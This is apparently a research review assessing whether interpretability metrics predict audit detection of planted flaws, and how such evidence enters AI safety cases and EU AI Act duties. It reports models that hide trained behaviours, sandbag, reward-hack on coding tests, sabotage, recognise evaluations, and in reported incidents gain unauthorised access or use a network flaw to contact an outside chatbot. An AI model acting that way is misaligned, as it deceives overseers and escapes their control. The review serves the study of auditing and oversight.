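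The researchers then looked for the features in each SAE that most changed the model's confidence about the next token. Steering with only these features raised the average steering score on one language model from 0.133 to 0.328. Interpretability scores did not predict the size of such gains (tau-b = −0.07, interval −0.20 to 0.07). The researchers conclude that interpretability is an insufficient proxy for steering performance and, for the most effective features, is "at best irrelevant and potentially detrimental".

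The first conclusion follows from the modest correlation, but the second is too strong because each gain is a percentage of the SAE's starting score. Suppose one SAE improves from 0.20 to 0.40 and another from 0.10 to 0.30. The second has the larger gain, 200 percent against 100, but the first still steers better. Interpretability could therefore fail to predict gains and still predict which SAE steers best after the selection. Both results also concern averages for whole SAEs, not single labels.

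### Comparisons with simpler methods

A score can rank SAEs correctly even if none of them is worth using. Chanin summarizes three studies from 2025 that tested whether SAEs are useful by comparing them with simpler methods on the same tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers to detect concepts in a language model's activations. Classifiers that used SAE features did worse than logistic regression on the activations, including when data were scarce, when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. Wu and colleagues found that steering with SAEs worked less well than asking for the concept in the prompt, and less well than steering with the average difference between activations on texts with and without the concept. A team at Google DeepMind reported similarly negative results on a safety-related detection task.

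Karvonen and colleagues also found that simpler methods outperformed SAEs on several of SAEBench's tasks. But classifiers that used a few SAE features identified concepts more accurately than a simple baseline that used the same number of the language model's own units. The baseline's accuracy was 0.65.

An auditor who suspects that the hiring model uses surnames would therefore probably do better training an ordinary classifier than searching through feature labels. But the comparisons do not cover searching for faults that nobody suspects, which is the task where an auditor most needs the labels.

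### Detection rates and false alarms

To measure auditability, a researcher gives auditors a set of models, only some of which have a known flaw, and fixes the auditors' access, tools and time. The detection rate is the share of flawed models in which auditors find the flaw, and the false-alarm rate is the share of models without the flaw in which they report one. The detection rate means little alone, since an auditor who flags every model would have a perfect one. If 50 of 1,000 hiring models rely on a proxy for race, and auditors flag 80 percent of these and 10 percent of the others, they will flag 40 models correctly and 95 wrongly.

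Most published audits are too small to estimate either rate well. In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams investigated a language model without knowing what objective the company had trained into it. Three teams found the objective, which was to exploit the system that grades models during training (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). With only four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate from about 19 to 99 percent. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an automated auditor found seven of ten planted behaviors.

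In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately do badly on tests. They used ten models and one team of auditors, and they warn that nobody can estimate detection rates from such a game. A team can't repeat the game once it knows the answers. The researchers also don't count a method's success as strong evidence if the method separated the models only after the auditors had learned which ones were underperforming.

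Audit studies rarely include harmless models for comparison. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which made them easier to catch. Two harmless models are also far too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since an auditor with a rate of 80 percent could still clear both by chance.

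### A benchmark for auditing tools

An automated auditor can repeat an audit many times because it remembers nothing from earlier runs. Sheshadri and colleagues used this to compare auditing tools on 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, making up citations about AI safety or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and had been further trained not to admit it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and sometimes had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behavior.

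With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools did not use the target model's internals. In one, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Tools that read or changed the target's activations helped in some cases and hurt in others, depending on how the researchers had trained the behavior into the model. When they had trained it on documents describing its behavior and used their weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points.

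SAE features helped little on average for any type of model, but they could make a large difference in a particular case. One model was skeptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight of 16 when it could also see the model's active SAE features and their labels. Some of these features concerned regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the auditor to ask about AI policy. With other tools, it succeeded on the same model in 14 or 15 runs.

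These rates measure only detection. All 56 models had a planted behavior, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right, so it could include nine wrong guesses without penalty. An auditing method that produced that many false positives would not be much use in practice.

### Whether any metric predicts audit success

No one appears to have shown that auto-interpretability scores, circuit faithfulness, deletion metrics or any other interpretability metric predicts how often auditors find a flaw. To show this, a researcher would have to give auditors several tools with different scores and check whether the higher-scoring tools helped them find more flaws without raising more false alarms.

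Because full audits were too slow for choosing between versions of a tool, Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool's output separately. One score measured whether a language model could guess the hidden behavior from the output alone. For another, a language model that knew the behavior judged how much of the output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to improve the audits.

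How the auditor used its tools explains much of this gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without the second model to write openings, the auditor never used it. Noisy tools also distracted it from questions that would have worked. In other runs, it had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test results. The SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code. A tool's usefulness therefore depends on the auditor, and a more capable one might use the same evidence better.

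Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Pando*, using an experiment close to the hiring audit. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions about cases with ten fields, such as a car's color, brand and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule based on one to four of the fields. The auditor, GPT-5.1, saw ten cases with the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and wrote down its guess at the rule. Another language model applied this guess to new cases, and the audit's score was the share of cases where the result matched the audited model's decision.

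They also measured what each tool's output depended on. A tool scores the importance of every field, and these scores may vary because a field is in the hidden rule or for unrelated reasons, such as which field it is. The second column of the table shows how much of the variance came from whether the field was in the rule, after controlling for the field's identity and value. The other columns give the auditor's accuracy in percent. Some models had also learned to give reasons for their decisions, either true or false.

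| What the auditor saw besides the ten cases | Variance due to the rule | Models that give no reasons | Models that give true reasons | Models that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| RelP, a refined gradient method | 0.56 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Simple gradients | 0.19 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens, which reads likely next words from a middle layer | 0.02 | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
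| SAE features chosen by gradient | 0.00 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| The model's stated reasons | | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |

Only the two tools whose numbers depended most on the hidden rule clearly helped the auditor, and the one with the larger share helped more. RelP helped even more with naming the right fields. For models that gave no reasons, it raised the auditor's score from 61.6 to 78.4 percent on a scale that penalizes both missed and wrongly named fields. Much of that advantage disappeared when the auditor also had to work out exact cutoffs, such as a risk above 70.

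A valid auditability metric should have this kind of relation, but the evidence comes from only a handful of tools, and Zhong and colleagues calculated the variance for only one of their three types of decision. Developers also can't calculate this number for an ordinary model, because they would need to know the rule that the auditor is looking for. The result still suggests that auditors need a measure of whether a feature affects the model's decisions, which a detection score doesn't provide.

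### The same flaw planted in different ways

All of these audits depend on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. A tool's success in finding the flaw may be due partly to how the researchers planted it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026) by planting the same three harmless quirks in several ways: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations.

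The researchers trained quirks into two small language models using seven methods. Some methods added the quirk to a finished model by training it on example conversations, documents describing the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers. Another mixed the quirk into the pairs of answers from the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. The researchers adjusted the training so that the different versions of each quirk appeared about equally often, since otherwise a tool might find one version more easily only because it was stronger. They then used four tools that read or alter activations on the 61 resulting models.

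The tools' success varied widely between versions of the same quirk. Versions with the quirk mixed into their original training were usually among the hardest to diagnose, but otherwise no training method was consistently easy or hard. Which methods were harder changed with the quirk, the tool, and sometimes between the two language models. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation, though the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk.

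Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by training a clean model on a quirky model's conversations. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, revealed the quirk in 16.3 percent of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1 percent on the models trained directly. The new models had learned the quirk from text in their teachers' ordinary style. The researchers suggest that direct training leaves traces of its unnatural data, which make the quirk easier to find.

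In Messick's terms, the training method is a source of construct-irrelevant variance. If an employer plants a stand-in for race in copies of its hiring model and auditors detect it in 80 percent of the copies, that rate reflects the planting method as well as the auditors and their tools. Planting the stand-in in several ways would at least show how much the rate depends on the method. The models in this study had only about a billion parameters and no dangerous behavior, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models. But Sheshadri and colleagues also found large differences between training methods in a 70-billion-parameter model, although they did not match how strongly each version showed its behavior.

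### Scores for written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read it without looking inside the network. A person or another language model can score this text for readability (whether a reader can follow each step) and completeness (whether the steps lead all the way to the answer). The text can be readable and complete even if the steps played no part in producing the answer.

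In *Pando*, for example, some models give false reasons for their decisions. One might say that it decided based on the user's authorization and trust score, when its decision depended on whether logging was off. The false reasons had the same form as the true ones, so a grader judging readability and completeness would have no grounds for preferring the true ones. True reasons raised auditors' accuracy from 73.0 to 81.8 percent, while false ones lowered it from 75.0 to 73.1 percent (see the table). The models gave these short reasons after answering, and longer reasoning before an answer may influence the answer more.

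Researchers need to check written reasoning against what changes the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The researcher adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and asks the question again without it. If the answer changes, the hint mattered, and faithful reasoning should mention it. This tests whether the reasoning is complete by experiment instead of by a grader's impression, but only for one planted influence. Hase and Potts (2026) found that a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests improved them by only 2 points on a more general set of benchmark questions.

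Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained language models to explain their own behavior, then tested whether the explanations helped other language models predict how changing the prompt would alter that behavior. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A study that tested only weak predictors would have found that the explanations helped. None of this research shows that a score for readability or completeness predicts what human auditors find.

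### From planted flaws to natural ones

Even a perfect detection rate on planted flaws would not show that auditors can find flaws nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools on natural behavior after first establishing its causes through experiments. An automated investigator looked for unexpected behavior in a language model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. It then edited the prompts and measured how often the behavior still occurred.

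In one case, misleading input names caused the language model Gemma to misread a line of computer code. The line defined a function with two inputs called "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the highest result. Gemma got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, was then given the original conversation and had to predict whether a particular edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as changing the behavior if it made the behavior at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15 points. Opus sometimes also had SAE features with their labels, an activation oracle, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. All three had helped in earlier audits of planted flaws, but none improved Opus's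 predictions for either of the two language models tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

The researchers attribute the difference to what each kind of flaw leaves in the activations. Training that plants a quirk often makes a concept active where it doesn't belong. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can find it by looking for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behavior, however, is usually already in the prompt. The tools' descriptions nearly always included the cause and the behavior but rarely the connection between them. For edits that changed the behavior, descriptions from the tool that writes ordinary language included an explicit statement of the causal relation in only 0.6 percent of cases.

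Suppose an employer trains a hiring model to prefer applicants who play lacrosse, as a stand-in for a model that learned this preference from past hiring decisions. The trained model's "lacrosse" feature might be active even on applications that don't mention the sport, which would make an auditor suspicious. In a model that learned the preference from past decisions, the feature might be active only on applications that mention lacrosse, and the same might be true in a model that ignores lacrosse when it evaluates applicants. The label would be accurate in these two models, so the auditor could not use it to tell them apart.

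The negative result has limits. The tools could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how accurate the predictions could have been, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict. Opus also only had to judge a suggested cause, whereas an auditor may want a tool mainly for ideas about where to look. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues doubt that the tools have shown much value for generating such ideas either. In four published cases, the tool that writes ordinary language had suggested the cause of a strange behavior, and they report that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behavior alone.

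The employer could use the same approach to test labels on flaws that nobody planted. It could edit real applications to find out which details change its model's decisions, then give the unedited applications and the labels to auditors who can't run such experiments. The share of those details that the auditors identified would be the detection rate, and the details they wrongly flagged would be the false alarms. The test would cover only stand-ins that someone can find by editing applications, but auditors need the labels most for stand-ins that can't be found that way.

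## Interpretability scores in safety cases

An employer that has audited its hiring model still has to decide whether to use it, and may have to defend that decision to people who took no part in the audit. Companies in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power defend such decisions with a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers of the most advanced models could use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

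### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system in its setting. The employer's claim might be "using this model to screen applications does not create an unacceptable risk of racial discrimination". The employer breaks this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test: that matched applications get the same decision, that the model contains no stand-in for race, and that human reviewers catch unfair rejections. The employer then gives evidence for each claim. The employer also has to give an argument that connects the levels, which includes explaining why the top claim follows from the smaller ones.

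Kane's interpretation/use argument goes from a score up to a decision, the reverse of a safety case, which starts with a top-level claim and goes down to the evidence. If a developer offers a detection score of 0.90 as evidence that "the model contains no stand-in for race", they have to justify all five of Kane's inferences before the score supports that claim or any claim above it in the safety case.

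Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four more modest claims. Two are that such misalignment is unlikely given experience with earlier models, and unlikely given the alignment assessment, Anthropic's investigation of how its models behave and why. The other two are that it is "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and "somewhat unlikely" given a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models. These four claims add up to the stronger one only if the reasons behind them don't all fail together.

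### Where an interpretability result could enter

An investigator can search a model's internals for a dangerous mechanism and report finding none. An employer might look for a stand-in for race, and an AI company for a hidden goal. The value of such a report depends on how often the search would find the mechanism if it existed, and no commonly used metric measures this.

A developer can also use interpretability to argue that a monitor relies on the right signal. Suppose a company runs a classifier on its model's activations to catch deception, and the classifier flags 95 percent of the deceptive answers in a test set. It may have learned to recognize deception, or only the style of the prompts that researchers used to provoke it. A classifier that recognizes only the style will miss deception in ordinary work. Developers can use control tasks to help distinguish the two cases. They can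 also suppress the signal the classifier uses and check whether the model deceives less often.

A safety case might also claim that reviewers understood the model well enough to predict how it will act in untested situations. Neither a detection score nor the reviewers' own impression is good evidence for this claim, so the company would have to test its reviewers' predictions on new situations.

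### What companies have used

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports contain the clearest examples of interpretability in an argument for releasing a model. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. The *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 came to a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6.

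Anthropic argued in three steps that Opus 4.6 has no consistent dangerous goals: its usual training is unlikely to produce them, its alignment assessment found no evidence of them, and the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment. Interpretability investigations were one of four sources for the assessment, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. Anthropic also cited "exploratory" interpretability work as one reason to think the model could not have undermined the assessment. It considered none of the three steps sufficient alone. It said its case was somewhat weaker for dangerous goals that appear only in particular situations, because that case depends more on which scenarios it had tested.

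The same report discusses a model that has dangerous goals but does nothing noticeable for many months because it can't risk getting caught. Good behavior would then be insufficient evidence of good goals. Anthropic thought this very unlikely, mainly because it would have expected to see less successful attempts first. It was "further reassured" by the limited white-box work it had done on recent models, which examines a model's internals as well as its output. Interpretability therefore added only a little to the argument in the case where evidence from behavior is weakest.

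Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, repeats that reassurance almost word for word. The sources it lists for its judgment about the model's alignment are an audit, pilot use inside the company, monitoring of training, experience with earlier models and tests of covert capabilities. It does not list interpretability separately, though the audit may include it.

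The system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Mythos Preview went into more detail. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to pick out the features that seemed to affect the output. The labels on these features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". These findings are qualitative, and anyone relying on them needs to know how accurate those particular labels are.

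By November 2026 Anthropic was also publishing a score for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

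This number makes the model look worse, because a model's good behavior in tests is weaker evidence about its behavior elsewhere if it often recognizes tests and adjusts its choices. Anthropic's August report had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. But cheema objects that the wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common the awareness is, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much it changes behavior or in which direction. A model that behaves better when it notices a test is a much bigger problem than one that only becomes more careful with formatting.

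The other 57 percent of transcripts scored between 1, for no sign of awareness in the readouts, and 5, for weak evidence or awareness with no connection to the model's actions. The model may still have recognized some of those tests, because the scores reflect only what the tools detected. A better tool or more artificial scenarios could have raised the figure from 36 to 43 percent even if the model had not changed. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to run the same procedure on the same scenarios for both models, and include some transcripts of real work to see how often the judge finds test awareness when there is no test.

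Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes an earlier analysis, of Mythos Preview, that went further. Anthropic looked for signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in the model's activations, then suppressed them and checked whether its behavior changed. This kind of intervention directly addresses cheema's question if suppressing unrelated directions of the same strength has less effect.

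Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The reason was greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, rather than interpretability scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept that rating and referred to the August report for the argument.

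OpenAI has relied on other kinds of evidence. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its most advanced models. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes these layers in detail. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release.

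The closest thing to an interpretability metric in that summary is "monitorability", or how easily a monitor can catch a model misbehaving. OpenAI tests for it during training and before release. In its example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out. Monitorability is a form of auditability, but it concerns written reasoning and doesn't use scores for features or circuits. OpenAI also stated that it can't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.

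Outsiders have limited ways to compare these practices. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card with earlier ones and with system cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents are rather than how safe the models are.

### How far a high score should move a reviewer

If a company did put an auto-interpretability score into a safety case, a reviewer would have to decide how much to believe because of it. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

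$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\lnot H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\lnot H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \lnot H)}$$

Here $H$ is the claim, $\lnot H$ is its denial and $E$ is the evidence. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the evidence would turn up if the claim were true with how often it would if the claim were false.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a feature is meaningful, in the sense that it reflects something the model learned and uses, and the feature's label then gets a high score. If 90 percent of meaningful features and 80 percent of meaningless ones get high scores, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.80, or 1.125, and the reviewer's belief rises to about 53 percent. If only 10 percent of meaningless features scored high, the ratio would be 9 and the belief would rise to 90 percent. The same score can therefore be weak or strong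 evidence depending on how often meaningless features score high, and a company that publishes only the scores of its own features leaves that rate out.

The nearly equal average scores of ordinary and partly random autoencoders suggest that the ratio can be close to 1. But the ratio depends on the share of features in each group that pass some threshold, which averages don't show. A stricter null model, with a frozen random encoder, gives a higher ratio, because only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7. If 90 percent of an ordinary autoencoder's features did, the ratio would be 3, and a reviewer who started with 50 percent confidence would end with 75 percent.

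Many weak results can add up to stronger evidence. Ten independent results with a ratio of 1.125 each have a combined ratio of about 3.2, which would raise the reviewer's confidence from 50 to 76 percent. But ten scores from the same scoring model on the same texts are far from independent, and together may be little more informative than one.

### What "we looked and found nothing" is worth

Most of the interpretability evidence in Anthropic's case against hidden goals is an absence: investigators looked and saw no sign of them. Its value depends on two rates. Let $p$ be the reviewer's initial belief that a dangerous mechanism $M$ is present, $d$ the tool's detection rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. After a search that finds nothing, the belief should be

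$$P(M\mid \text{nothing found})=\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

The table starts from a belief of 10 percent and assumes no false alarms.

| Detection rate of the search | Belief that the mechanism is present, after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A reviewer who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell which row applies. If the rate could be anywhere from 20 to 90 percent, the search might have barely lowered the risk or lowered it ninefold. If a tool raises the alarm equally often with and without the mechanism, the absence of an alarm is not evidence either way, however sensitive the tool is.

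The detection rate is the share of the relevant material that the search covers, multiplied by how often the investigator recognizes a problem there, so it can't exceed the coverage however accurate the investigator is. If an autoencoder captures 70 percent of the mechanisms that matter and the investigator recognizes 80 percent of the problems in those, the detection rate is 56 percent, and the belief in the example falls only to 4.7 percent.

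Anthropic had this problem in 2026 with a search unrelated to interpretability. In July, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident. That incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, whose sabotage report appeared the following month. The missed incident shows that a large search can overlook a serious event because the relevant transcript was never included. It doesn't refute the sabotage report, which concerned consistent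 dangerous goals and not every kind of misconduct.

Audits of models with planted problems can be used to estimate the detection rate, but the estimate is imprecise when there are few trials. The auditor who caught all three saboteurs in one of the auditing games could have a true detection rate as low as 29 percent, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval. At that rate, finding nothing would lower a 10 percent probability that the model has a problem only to about 7 percent. The detection rate may also be lower for problems that nobody planted, and lower still for a model that hides its goals.

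Anthropic does some of this work for its other tools. For Mythos Preview, it tested the recall of its training monitor, which is the share of known problems that the monitor catches. It admitted that it had not measured how well another check works, one that screens training tasks for flaws a model could exploit. That check had found many flaws, but the model's behavior during training showed that the check had also missed some. The admission is useful because readers then know not to assume a high detection rate when the check finds nothing.

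A score in the Opus 4.6 report has the same gap. Anthropic believed its training tasks were too narrow to encourage a model to seek power, but knew of no precise definition of "narrow" to check them against, so it had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or far-reaching goals. Excluding a few tasks where the grader failed to run, none scored above 18. To know whether 18 is low, readers would need Opus 4.5's scores for tasks written to reward power-seeking. The result would be reassuring if those tasks scored 85, but would mean very little if they scored 20.

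### The case for using imperfect metrics

Interpretability can still belong in a company's safety case, because several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and four independent lines of evidence all turn out favorably. If each result is twice as likely for a model without a hidden goal as for a model with one, the odds of a hidden goal fall from 1:4 to 1:64, which is a probability of about 1.5 percent. Interpretability is attractive as one of these lines of evidence because a model may have much less control over its activations than over what it says.

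The calculation fails if the lines of evidence share a weakness. If one error could produce all four favorable results, they count as one, and the belief falls only to 11 percent. Reynolds points out that shared data or a shared model lineage can make support look independent when it isn't. Anthropic is right to claim only that its sources are "often independent". The case in the Opus 4.6 report rests partly on the previous model, Opus 4.5, having shown no sign of hidden goals in wide use, and partly on Opus 4.5's scoring of training tasks. If Opus 4.5 had hidden goals, both parts could have failed together.

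For some questions, nothing better than an imperfect metric is available. If a model never acts on its goals, for example, more tests of its behavior wouldn't expose them. This is a reason to improve the metric, but it doesn't raise the metric's detection rate. Other questions have alternatives. Simple classifiers have often beaten autoencoder features at detecting known concepts, and a company can reduce its dependence on understanding the model by restricting what the model can do. OpenAI has a record of how such controls performed in one real incident. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. This is only one incident, and the work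 was stopped slowly, but a reviewer can interpret all three times without a theory of what goes on inside the model.

The best case for imperfect metrics is that they can serve as warnings. Consider a tool that raises an alarm for 30 percent of models with a dangerous mechanism and 3 percent of models without one. If the initial probability that a model has such a mechanism is 10 percent, an alarm raises it to 53 percent, which is ample reason to delay a release and investigate. The absence of an alarm lowers it only to 7.4 percent, so it is weak evidence that the model is safe. An active feature labeled "avoiding suspicion" can justify a closer look even if the label is often wrong, because investigating a false alarm takes a few days and missing a dangerous mechanism could do far more harm.

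In practice, it is hard to use a tool as a warning system without also treating the absence of a warning as evidence of safety. Once a company has run the tool and written "no evidence of dangerous goals", readers will count that sentence in the model's favor, and the people who wrote it may too. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of research on networks' internals. A company could limit this risk by deciding before the search which findings would stop a release, and by publishing the detection rate next to every null result. If it doesn't know the rate, it should not treat a null result as reassurance, but it should still act on any alarm.

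### Judging confidence in a safety case

Lee, Liu, Jiao and colleagues argued in 2026 that rigorous interpretability should count as model evaluation. Barez and colleagues cite them among researchers who want interpretability to produce claims that others can falsify and reproduce, and to become more useful in evaluating models. Treating interpretability as evaluation would help most by leading readers to expect more of it. A company that reports a capability test normally states the tasks and the scoring rule. For a comparable interpretability result, it would state which features or circuits the investigators examined, what they would have counted as a problem, and how the same search did on models with and without a known problem. Few of the scores discussed so far would meet that standard today, so the position is better read as a condition the scores should meet than as a claim that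 they already do.

Reproducing such a result also requires access to the model. Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports but gives the full text to an internal team and some outside reviewers. It published its 2025 pilot report with an internal review and an independent review by METR. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

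Even assessors with full access need something definite to check, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that they have it. She argues that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught models to do well on the published alignment tests. The August claims about misalignment illustrate the first problem. "Somewhat unlikely" could mean 40 percent to one reader and 15 percent to another, and outsiders have no rule they could apply to combine four such phrases into "very unlikely".

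Putting a probability on every claim would make the combination explicit, but it could make guesses look like measurements. Reynolds rejects a single score for how well the evidence supports an argument, because it would hide which steps are weak. He would give each step one of three verdicts: supported by a stated standard, defeated by specific evidence, or unresolved because the evidence is missing or too imprecise. Each verdict should also list its limits, including any evidence that only another party can supply.

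In the employer's safety case, the claim that matched applications get the same decision might then be "supported, for the 40 details that the employer varied". Despite the detection score of 0.90, the claim that the model contains no stand-in for race would be "unresolved" until someone measures how often auditors with these labels find a stand-in when the model contains one. The employer could still use the model, but it would have to justify that decision with the matched applications and the human reviewers, and state that it is relying on them.

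## Interpretability scores in law and technical standards

A reviewer who doubts a score in a safety case can disregard it and rely on the other evidence. This is much harder if a law or an official standard makes the score a condition for selling the system. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interpret certain AI systems, but it doesn't specify how to measure this. Technical standards may specify a method, and their drafters could be tempted to use existing metrics.

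### What the AI Act requires

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as screening job applications and judging whether people are creditworthy, and Annex I covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the "provider" and the organization that uses it is the "deployer", so in the hiring audit the employer is the deployer.

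The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that deployers can understand. Where applicable, these must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to enable the people who oversee the system to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

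Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people outside the organization deploying an AI system demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of almost any system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant could probably use this right.

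| Provision | Who has to understand | What they have to understand | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Deployers | The output, well enough to use it appropriately | December 2, 2027 (Annex III) or August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 14 | People who oversee the system | Its capacities, limitations and output | The same dates |
| Article 86 | People affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2, 2026 |

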